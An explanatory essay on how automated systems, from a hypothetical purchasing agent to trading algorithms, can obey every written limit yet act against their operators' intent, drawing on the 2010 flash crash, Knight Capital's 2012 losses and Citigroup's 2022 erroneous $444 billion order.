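# When an automated system stays within its limits but outside its operator's intent

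## What it means to delegate within limits

People and firms hand many decisions to automated systems, including software that sends share orders to an exchange, flight-control computers, air-defence batteries and, more recently, AI agents that run errands such as shopping. They usually let the system act alone within written limits, such as a maximum order size, a target category or a spending cap, and rely on those limits to keep its behaviour acceptable. Sometimes the system obeys every limit and still does something that nobody responsible for it wanted.

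In a hypothetical case, an office manager sets an automated purchasing agent to keep the supply cupboard stocked, with a cap of $500 per purchase. Over one weekend, the agent makes 40 purchases of $500 each, spending $20,000. The manager had expected a bill of a few hundred dollars, but the payment software approves every purchase because none exceeds the cap.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an automated system acts, here the company. The operator is the person who sets it running, here the manager. The envelope, E, is the set of actions that the written and enforced limits allow. The intent, I, is the set of actions the principal would accept if asked, whether or not anyone wrote them down. With perfect limits, E and I would be the same set, but in practice they only partly overlap. Some actions are permitted but unintended (in E but outside I), like the $20,000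 weekend. Others are intended but forbidden (in I but outside E). For example, if the office printer breaks and a new one costs $620, the cap blocks the purchase even though the manager would happily approve it.

Perhaps none of the 40 purchases is objectionable on its own, since a $500 order of paper and toner is roughly what the agent is for. The objection is to all 40 together, so the members of both sets have to be whole courses of action, over a weekend or a month. A per-purchase limit that allows purchase x and purchase y also allows x followed by y, and so on without end, but someone who would accept either purchase may well refuse the pair. Lowering the limit does not fix this. At $50 a purchase, the agent needs 400 purchases to reach $20,000, which is not many for software.

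An aggregate limit caps the total effect of many actions, so it directly addresses repetition. US government purchase cards place such limits on human buyers. The U.S. Department of Transportation caps each cardholder's total monthly purchases and restricts the types of business where the card works. The federal micro-purchase threshold, under which officials may use simplified purchasing procedures, is $15,000 and applies to the aggregate amount of an acquisition, according to GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment*.

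The card rules also depend on the buyer's knowledge and motive. Under the U.S. Army's *Use of the Government commercial purchase card*, cardholders may not break a requirement into several purchases "merely to avoid" the rules that apply above the threshold. The federal card guidance *Split Purchases* treats a series of similar purchases as a split when the buyer knew the total at the first purchase and that total exceeds the single-purchase limit. A supervisor can question a clerk about knowledge and motive, but a payment gateway cannot determine either from a transaction. The purchasing agent might not fall under the split-purchase rule at all. If it reordered 40 times because a faulty stock sensor kept reporting an empty shelf, nobody could have known the total at the start.

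The natural response to the bad weekend is to tighten the envelope, but this can also block purchases the operator wants. Replacing E with a smaller set inside it shrinks the permitted but unintended remainder or leaves it unchanged, and enlarges the intended but forbidden remainder or leaves it unchanged. With the cap at $100, 40 purchases cost at most $4,000, but the agent can no longer buy a $350 chair. With a monthly total of $2,000 on top of the original cap, the agent stops after four purchases that weekend, but it also can't buy the $6,000 of desks the company needs in the month when it moves. To remove only unintended actions, a limit must use some measurable quantity on which wanted and unwanted actions differ. Price is a poor one, because $500 of toner that the office needs costs the same as $500 of toner that it already has. Using further quantities helps, though formal results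 on incomplete specification bear on how much.

Limits also differ in how firmly they hold. A hard limit stops an action and cannot be overridden by the user, while a soft limit produces a warning that the user can dismiss. Hard limits often sit on a firm's own servers. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes trading firms whose orders cannot leave the internal gateway if they breach a control. Only hard limits shrink the envelope, because a soft limit depends on somebody paying attention to the warning. Soft limits are useful because a manager can dismiss the warning with one click when an order is fine, whereas a hard limit would block the order. But when an agent runs unattended over a weekend, there may be nobody to respond to a warning.

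### Failures that look similar

Some unwelcome bills come from a failure to enforce the limits rather than from a mismatch between the limits and the operator's intent. Suppose the agent bypasses the payment check and places a $900 order that its limits prohibit. The solution is to fix the check, since changing the limits would not help.

Suppose the company wants the agent to buy up a scarce medicine and resell it to desperate people, and sets the limits accordingly. The limits may then match the company's intent exactly. But the intent itself is wrong, and better limits would only make the agent carry it out more faithfully.

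It is harder to tell whether an action was outside the principal's intent or the principal has since changed their mind. Suppose an agent buys $400 of mugs with the company's logo on Monday, which the manager would gladly have approved, and the company changes its name on Tuesday. The purchase was within the manager's intent when the agent made it. The test has to be what the principal would have accepted at the time of the action, given what could be known then. This is hard to apply because the question usually comes up after a loss, when the principal has every reason to remember having wanted something narrower. Past orders, instructions and budgets that predate the action are therefore better evidence than the principal's later testimony.

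Regulators sometimes group two of these failures together. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". An agent that exceeds its actual authority may have broken a limit, but one that exceeds only its intended authority has not. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's site by Ruppert, one of its executives, repeats the warning and adds that AI agents, unlike human employees, "lack tacit knowledge". This is probably too strong as a general claim about agents built on language models, which pick up a good deal of common sense from their training text. It holds better for knowledge of a particular firm. A new clerk with a $500 limit soon learns what the office usually spends, and asks before going far beyond it. Much human delegation has relied on this unwritten knowledge,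 so the written limits could stay crude.

### Risk appetite and risk limits

Banks have separate terms for the risk a principal will accept and the risk its agents may take. The standard definitions come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Risk capacity is the most risk an institution can take on before it breaches the constraints set by its capital, liquidity and obligations to customers and shareholders. Risk appetite is the total level and types of risk it is willing to take within that capacity to meet its objectives. Risk limits are quantitative measures, based on forward-looking assumptions, that divide that total among business lines, legal entities, risk categories and concentrations.

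Risk appetite is thus close to intent, and limits are close to the envelope. The board approves a risk appetite statement, and the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer "translate those expectations into targets and constraints" for the business lines. The trader or trading program receives the constraints, but not any part of the board's intent that they fail to capture.

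Some parts of a risk appetite statement are hard to translate into limits because they are hard to quantify. The Financial Stability Board wants the statement to cover reputation, conduct, money laundering and unethical practices as well as losses, and asks that limits on such risks be measurable, at least through qualitative assessment. A person can assess a trading desk this way once a quarter, but it is much less clear how software could assess an order this way in a millisecond.

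Individual limits can also add up to more risk than the operator intended. Suppose a board is willing to lose $60 million in a bad month and gives each of ten desks a loss limit of $10 million, assuming that no more than six will have a bad month at once. In a crash, all ten desks lose $10 million. Each is within its limit, but the bank loses $100 million, which is $40 million more than the board was willing to lose. The principles therefore call for institutions to consider how risks interact and compound across business lines, and to stress-test the whole institution as well as its parts. They also include the caveat that more limits are not always better, since the number has to balance comprehensiveness against the cost and effectiveness of monitoring.

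Limits can also block an action that management would want. When a good opportunity would take one business line over its limit, management may raise that limit, for example by moving unused room from another line, provided the total stays within the agreed risk appetite. This works because a person notices the opportunity and asks for a higher limit.

The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *SSM supervisory statement on governance and risk appetite* (2016) reports on a review of the large banks that the ECB supervises. The review found limits set at levels that did not manage risk-taking effectively, and too few limits on concentrations, such as heavy exposure to a single borrower, sector or country. Some banks had weak procedures for handling a breach, or none, and poor data aggregation hampered the reporting of breaches. The ECB thought all the institutions could improve how they extended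 the framework to individual entities and business lines, which is the step that turns a board's wishes into numerical limits for a desk. About 30% of the frameworks were less than 18 months old, and another 12% were still under development.

Those findings are ten years old, and banks may well have improved since. Elderson (2026) writes in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* that the ECB will replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture, which drew more than 1,000 comments in consultation, with a report on good practices due in the first quarter of 2027. A bank can comply fully with the law without following any of those practices if its own arrangements are sound.

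### The semantic gap

Engineers met a similar problem when they tried to write down what a self-driving car should do. Bergenhem and colleagues, in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), described a "semantic gap" that grew as the tasks of a car's electronics became partly implicit. Burton, Habli and colleagues took up the term in *Mind the Gaps* (2019) and defined it as the difference between people's implicit intentions for a system and the explicit specification engineers build from. A specification is broader than a set of limits because it also covers what the system should do, but both fall short of intent for the same reasons.

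Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The surroundings are too complex and changeable for anyone to describe fully beforehand. The system itself is complex and may change as it learns. People also hand it decisions that used to rest on human interpretation and ethical judgement, which nobody had needed to write down while a human was making them. City driving has all three. A driver who meets an obstacle will cross a solid white line to get round it. The traffic code forbids this, but it is the intended behaviour. Other drivers expect it, so a car that holds rigidly to the code risks a collision from behind.

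Their other case is AI Clinician, an advisory system for treating sepsis in intensive care. It uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states. For each four-hour window, it recommends a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, each on a five-point scale. The doctors intend to cure the patient, but the system's specification is to take actions with a high predicted probability of moving the patient towards higher-scoring states. This leaves out much of what matters to the doctors. The system works only from the electronic record, which omits some of the movement of fluid in and out of the body, and it takes no account of the patient's history. So it may stay entirely within its specification and still make a recommendation no doctor would want, such as more fluid for a patient whom a doctor at the bedside could see was already waterlogged.

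Burton and colleagues think machine learning mostly replaces one difficulty with another. A system that learns from examples does not need a complete list of rules, but its engineers have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intent, which is no easier than specifying the behaviour in full. They describe an image classifier that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a person could not tell the frames apart.

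In both of their cases, giving the system less to do narrows the gap. Designers restrict automated cars to certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and with no overtaking, or to mapped districts of a city. Burton and colleagues say that such restrictions reduce the intended function, which is the same trade-off as in the purchasing example, made across an industry.

Burton and colleagues distinguish the semantic gap from two others with the same root causes. There is a responsibility gap when a system does harm and no person had enough control over the action, or enough understanding of it and its likely consequences, to deserve the blame. There is a liability gap when the injured party cannot recover compensation. In English law an employer is liable for an employee's negligence, but a machine is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so replacing the employee with a machine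 removes that claim. The victim must then show that the user or manufacturer was at fault, or that the product was defective, which is often difficult with a system that learns. Burton and colleagues propose a statute that would treat the system as a person solely to make its user liable. Britain has so far taken the narrower step of making insurers liable for harm caused by automated vehicles, under a 2018 Act.

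The semantic gap can exist without a responsibility gap or a liability gap. In the purchasing example, it opened when the manager set the cap at $500, and it would have existed even if the agent had never placed an order. There is no responsibility gap, because the manager could have worked out what a cap on each purchase still allows, and Burton and colleagues don't accept negligent ignorance as an excuse. There is no liability gap either, because the suppliers have been paid and nobody else is hurt.

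The example also shows a weakness in their scheme. Their summary places the semantic gap in the design phase and makes the manufacturer responsible for it. That suits a car or a clinical system. But when people delegate within limits, the customer often sets the limit long after the designers have finished, and the designers may not know what the customer wants.

### Why a principal can believe the system is constrained

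A principal in this position is usually sincere. The limits exist, and somebody has tested them. To test the $500 cap, an engineer submits an order for $501 and sees the software refuse it, then submits one for $499 and sees it go through. This shows whether the cap works, but not what the software can still do under it. A dozen more limits could each pass the same kind of test, and combinations of permitted actions would still be untested.

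Months of ordinary use can make a manager trust a spending cap that has never been tested. Suppose the agent places two or three orders a week at around $60 for six months and never comes near the cap. Its record would look the same if the cap were $5,000, or if there were no cap, because the office's ordinary use of paper kept spending down. If a sensor fails or a supplier's website lists single pens as boxes, ordinary use no longer keeps spending down, and the cap is the only limit left.

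Professional traders can make the same mistake. The FCA looked at ten firms that trade by algorithm on their own account and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, which check an order before it goes to market. But some firms ran simulations that lacked sophistication or did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions, and compliance staff at some firms had a weak grasp of what the controls were and how they worked. The FCA does not report any resulting losses. Still, a firm with these weaknesses could truthfully tell its board that the controls were in place while knowing little about what they would let through in difficult market conditions.

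Some of the better firms tested with the most turbulent periods of past market data, and updated the data as new periods of stress occurred. Many also kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms that described in words what each one was meant to do and sometimes listed its risk parameters. When an inventory includes both, a reviewer can compare the intent with the limits as they were recorded before anything went wrong, though the inventory itself does not stop an order.

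## The May 2010 sell programme and the US market access rule

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event now called the flash crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). Two regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by their staffs, traces the start of the fall to one mutual fund group's automated sell programme. As far as anyone has shown, the programme followed its settings throughout.

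The fund was selling E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A contract's notional value is $50 times the index, so with the index around 1,100, each was worth about $55,000. When a contract expires, the two sides settle the difference in cash rather than exchanging shares. The seller gains when the index falls, so a fund that owns shares can sell E-Minis to offset losses in a falling market while keeping the shares.

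*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the core of the regulators' account, which drew partly on the researchers' own early analysis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund set out to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. Its algorithm targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The fund had therefore limited the total quantity sold and its share of trading, but not the price it would accept or how soon the programme could finish.

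By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise, and the algorithm sold the other 40,000 contracts over the next few minutes. The disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

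The same fund had sold on this scale before. On that occasion, according to the CFTC and SEC, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it spent more than five hours selling the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

### How a volume target speeds up

Sellers often use a volume target to avoid disturbing the price. Selling 900 contracts in a minute is less disruptive when the market trades 10,000 in that minute than when it trades 2,000, and a seller who keeps to 9% of volume slows down automatically when trading is quiet. The rule works only if high volume means plenty of willing buyers, which is not the case when the same contracts keep changing hands.

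Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. Short-term traders buy these and trade contracts among themselves until the minute's volume reaches 30,000. The algorithm then sells 2,700, although there are no new buyers to hold them. The CFTC and SEC found such a burst just before the pause. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells many times a second, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

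The algorithm's own sales can also feed the loop. Let B be the volume that would occur each minute without the programme, and let k be the number of times that other traders resell each of its contracts within the minute. If the algorithm sells s contracts, total volume is V = B + (1 + k)s, and its sales in the next minute are 0.09V. With B at 10,000 and a starting volume of 10,000, the results are:

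| Resales of each contract (k) | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 5 | Sold in minute 10 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 4 | 900 | 1,606 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 9 | 900 | 3,686 | 5,862 | 16 minutes |

The rate levels off as long as 0.09(1 + k) is below 1. At 11 or more resales per contract, it exceeds 1, and sales grow every minute until the programme runs out of contracts. The model is only an illustration, because real traders don't resell at a constant rate, but the setting stays at 9% in every row. The actual programme averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute up to 2:45 and roughly 6,000 a minute afterwards. It sold fastest just after the bottom, when trading was frantic, because it took no account of price.

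### What the fund wanted

The regulators did not name the fund, but officials confirmed press reports that it was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the firm as explaining that its portfolio managers thought Europe's debt crisis was increasingly likely to spread to the United States and "decided to reduce the funds' equity exposure quickly". They chose E-Minis because that market is highly liquid, and the firm believed it could normally absorb trades of this size easily. In an earlier statement to the press, reported by CNNMoney (2010), Waddell called itself a "bona fide hedger" and said it had not intended to disrupt the markets. The regulators were satisfied that the trader was only hedging.

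The documents therefore show that the fund wanted to cut its exposure quickly. It is a reasonable inference that the fund did not want to sell into a collapse, since a hedge against a fall gives less protection if the fund's own selling has already pushed the price down. But Waddell never disowned the trade. It denied that its selling was disruptive and pointed out that the E-Mini rallied while it was still selling. Its statement gives no lowest acceptable price and does not explain the choice of a volume target.

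The earlier five-hour programme is better evidence of the fund's intent than anything the firm said afterwards, but it supports two readings. It suggests that the fund normally cared about price and timing, and so did not intend a 20-minute sale in a collapsing market. It also shows that the fund knew how to account for price and time and this time chose not to. On balance, the rapid selling was at least partly what the managers had asked for, but the crash, if the programme caused it, was probably outside the fund's intent.

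### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the E-Mini market, disputed the regulators' account the day after the date on their report. It said the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the programme was running. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the market fell most steeply, and more than half of its selling came while the market was rising. CME also said that its credit controls, order quantity limits and price bands had all worked as designed. That may well be true, but the fund sold in small orders, so a limit on the size of each order would not have stopped them.

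A time lag could explain why the algorithm's share of volume was 5% when its target was 9%. The algorithm set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled in the current minute, its share would be only 4.5%. It could therefore have been selling faster even as its share fell.

Percentage of volume is also a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues used transaction records from more than 15,000 accounts to identify the intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day and try to hold very little. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the fund was selling, on any of the four days studied, including 6 May. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term sellers outsold longer-term buyers by about 30,000 contracts. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of the difference, which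 carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

The study did not find that high-frequency traders changed their behaviour when prices fell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further, but this fitted their usual pattern. The study explains why the market could not absorb such a large, fast sale without a sharp fall in price. It does not test whether the sale caused the crash, since the researchers accept the regulators' account of the trigger and make no causal claim from their own regressions. CME has a commercial interest in defending its market, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

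Other researchers disagree about how the algorithm sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argues that it never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, it waited for buyers to come to it, which makes it harder to see how it drove the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. They also argue that the usual link between the prices of E-Minis and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash.

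In 2015, US authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. His software kept a block of large sell orders a few ticks (minimum price moves of a quarter of an index point) above the best asking price, close enough for other traders to see but unlikely to be filled. The CFTC alleged in *Release Number 7156-15* (2015) that he ran it for over two hours right up to the crash, and that this contributed to the conditions behind it. According to Hedgeweek, his orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book on the day of the crash.

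The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016) records that Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he also admitted every allegation in the CFTC's complaint. These admissions establish what he did, but a defendant's admission in a settlement is weak evidence of why a whole market fell.

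The timing is evidence against Navinder Sarao being the main cause of the crash. His layered orders were gone by 2:40 p.m., and the steepest fall began about two minutes later, according to CME's figures. He also activated the same program 3,653 times between 2010 and 2015, and the price fell by an average of a little more than one tick, or roughly 0.025%, while it ran. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* says there is no support for the claim that he caused the crash. Still, the 2010 investigation can't rule out that he contributed. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, said his team had CME's entire order book but did not look for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015).

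Several factors most likely contributed to the crash, and the sell programme is the largest that anyone has identified. The market was already volatile and short of buyers when the programme started, and might have absorbed the same sale on a calmer day.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC proposed the main US rule on pre-trade limits, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in January, more than three months before the crash. It adopted the final version in November as Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue. Some of them let customers trade under the broker's identity, so a customer's faulty software can leave the broker with debts it cannot pay.

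The market access rule requires a broker to have financial controls that are "reasonably designed" to stop certain orders before they reach the market. The broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself, and block orders that would exceed them in aggregate. To catch errors, it must also reject orders outside appropriate price or size parameters, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker also needs controls for compliance with securities regulation. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

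The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires the broker to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen its own limits. According to the National Law Review's summary of SEC staff guidance, there is a narrow exception that lets the broker assign some regulatory checks by contract to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, provided the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

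The market access rule contains no dollar figures, so each firm decides what threshold is appropriate, how large an order has to be before it looks like a mistake, and how long a "short period" lasts. This is sensible, because a limit that suits a small broker would stop a large one from doing business. But the rule can therefore require a limit without ensuring that it matches what anyone wants.

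The market access rule would not have applied to the sell programme, since it covers securities and the E-Mini is a future under the CFTC's supervision. Even an identical rule for futures would probably not have stopped it. CME put the fund's investment portfolio at $75 billion, so a $4.1 billion hedge was unlikely to breach a credit threshold. The orders were small, genuine and correctly priced. A cap on total sales over a short period could have caught them, but only if the broker had set it below the pace its customer requested.

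### Knight Capital

The market access rule had its first serious test on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. To prepare for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, its staff installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation.

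The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When 212 customer orders reached this eighth server, it kept sending small orders long after it had filled the originals.

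In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have, and lost over $460 million.

Knight's systems put trades that they could not match to a customer's order into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control that could stop orders. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

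The unwanted positions, long and short together, came to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. They grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a hard limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders in about a second. It might also have blocked legitimate trades on other days, because the account held several kinds of position. The SEC faulted Knight for having no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders, not for failing to enforce the $2 million limit. The loss under a compliant system would have depended on the threshold Knight chose. At $500 million, for example, the orders would have run for more than three minutes.

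Other controls also failed. A price limit of 9.5% did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that morning with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those too.

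Knight had reviewed its controls for the rule a year earlier and concluded that it complied. In that review, it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a separate violation. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

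Knight's trades were plainly unintended, but unlike the sell programme, they came from broken software, and a limit that could have contained the damage was not enforced. Rule 15c3-5 suits that problem well, because a firm can connect a threshold to order entry without working out why the orders are wrong. With the sell programme, somebody needed to notice that a correctly working instruction had become a bad idea.

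### Price limits for the whole market

Price limits, such as the one that paused the E-Mini for five seconds, stop trading when prices move too far, whoever is responsible. CME's software stops trades when a chain of automatic sell orders would carry the price beyond a set range, which for the E-Mini was six index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, so buyers have time to appear. Some did on 6 May, although the fund still had more than half its contracts to sell.

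The stock market had no equally quick trading halt that day. Its market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading, required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the index was down a little over 9% at its low. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as Rooney reported. Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced that rule. It prevents trades outside a moving price band around each stock's recent average price and pauses trading in the stock if its price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC made it permanent in 2019.

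The market-wide breakers now use the S&P 500 and lower thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the SEC made the current version of the breakers permanent in 2022. Both systems and Rule 15c3-5 appear to remain in force in 2026, the rule essentially as the SEC adopted it.

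At its low on 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 was more than 8% below the previous close, so the current rules would have halted trading, but only after most of the fall. The fund's algorithm could have resumed selling at 9% of volume when trading reopened.

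## Citigroup's $444 billion basket of May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's automated limits stopped more than half of it. An algorithm began selling the rest, and had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. The intended figure is on record, so each limit can be compared with it, whereas it is hard to say what the fund behind the 2010 sell programme wanted.

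The FCA investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order's path through the bank's systems almost minute by minute.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares, so a trader on its Delta One desk set out to hedge part of the risk by selling European shares from the index. The spreadsheet tool the desk normally used to calculate how much of each share to sell was not working, so the trader turned to the desk's order system, PTE, and chose a ready-made basket of 349 stocks, the MSCI Europe index without the UK.

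PTE has two boxes for the size of a basket, one for its notional value in dollars and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to roughly $444 billion.

The trader did check the size. One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by a benchmark price, by default the index's previous close. The data feed for that close was down, and PTE used a price of -1 instead. The field therefore showed -58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, pressed "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

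With a price of -1, the field always showed the number the trader had typed with a minus sign in front, so it no longer worked as a check on the entry, though it still looked like one. A blank field or an error message would have been safer, because the trader would have had to look elsewhere for the value.

### The limits in the order system

PTE then compared the basket with its limits, some hard and some soft.

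| Limit in PTE | Threshold | Type | Effect on 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | Soft | PTE could not calculate the total |
| Value of each stock's order | $50 million | Soft | Trader overrode the warnings |
| Value of each stock's order | $2 billion | Hard | Blocked 58 orders, together with the share limit |
| Number of shares in each stock's order | 200 million | Hard | Blocked 58 orders, together with the value limit |
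| Order as a share of the stock's average daily volume, sent through an algorithm | 30% | Soft | Trader overrode the warnings |
| The same, sent directly to market | 95% | Hard | Did not apply to this order |

The hard limit on each stock was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the entire basket that the trader meant to sell. Across 349 stocks, it allowed a basket of up to $698 billion, nearly 7,000 times the $100 million total at which the desk wanted a warning. The limit of 200 million shares lowers the maximum somewhat for stocks priced under $10. The $500 purchasing cap has the same problem, except that here the repetition happens within a single instruction.

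The mistaken basket averaged $1.27 billion a stock. If its value had been spread evenly, the $2 billion limit would not have blocked any orders. It blocked some because the index gives more weight to larger companies, and any stock that made up more than about 0.45% of the basket exceeded the limit. The two hard limits blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion and let the other 291 through.

A hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had had such a limit since May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion, but the bank had never extended it to the same order system in London.

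The limit on trading volume depended on the order's route to market. If the trader had sent the basket directly to market, PTE would have blocked any order above 95% of the stock's average daily volume, the number of shares that normally change hands in a day. Both regulators found that this would have stopped every order in the basket. The trader chose an algorithm instead, and on that route the only volume limit was the 30% warning. An algorithm can spread a large sale over a day and disturb the price less, which plausibly justifies a higher hard limit on that route but not the lack of one, because a sale larger than a normal day's trading is hard to complete in a day by any method.

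### 711 warnings in one window

The soft limits were much closer to what the desk wanted. The intended basket was worth $58 million, or about $166,000 a stock, so an order of more than $50 million in one stock was almost certainly a mistake. PTE produced 646 soft warnings, most of them about the $50 million and 30% limits.

The system listed the soft warnings in a single window together with 65 hard warnings. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading all 711 meant scrolling through 40 screens. At two seconds a line, that would take about 24 minutes, longer than the order was live. The trader could select "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling to the end.

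The warning about the basket's total value, which the bank called "wave notional", was at the bottom of the list. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Missing market data had now undermined both the trader's own check and the limit that should have caught a failure of that check.

When a control cannot work, it can either fail open, letting the action proceed, or fail closed, stopping it. The basket limit in effect failed open. If it had failed closed, it would have stopped the order, but also every legitimate basket during a data outage. The desk could probably have avoided stopping legitimate baskets, because PTE could calculate a total by adding up the individual orders, and did so moments later.

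After the hard limits had removed 58 orders, a second window appeared, titled "Final Trade Confirmation". It showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The FCA says that well-designed pop-ups help traders to pause and review an order. The first window was plainly a bad design, but the second was short and accurate, and it did not help either. This single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a clearer list of warnings might not have been enough.

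Traders may have learned from experience to ignore these windows. In November 2020, a faulty software update applied clients' price limits to the desk's own trades. When a trader sent a $12.5 million hedging basket, PTE displayed a warning. The trader closed the warning, and the loss was minor. The trader later explained that traders often saw that window because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before the incident, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits in PTE were appropriate, and that erroneous orders might reach the market as a result.

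Suppose a desk sees 20 such warning windows a day, or about 5,000 a year, and only one a year concerns a serious mistake. A trader who dismisses them all is right 4,999 times. If reading each one properly takes a minute, a careful trader spends more than 80 hours a year to catch that one mistake. Adding more soft limits makes this worse, unless the new warnings are much more likely than the old ones to identify a real mistake.

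Unsorted alerts had already cost Citigroup money in May 2018. A client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to enter matching orders to buy and sell at the closing price. Each order exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million, and the exchange rejected both. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares. They did not see the alert for the rejected sale until the closing auction was over, because the monitoring system neither linked related orders nor ranked alerts by size. The purchase was within the exchange's limit, but without the intended matching sale it pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

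### What the later controls stopped

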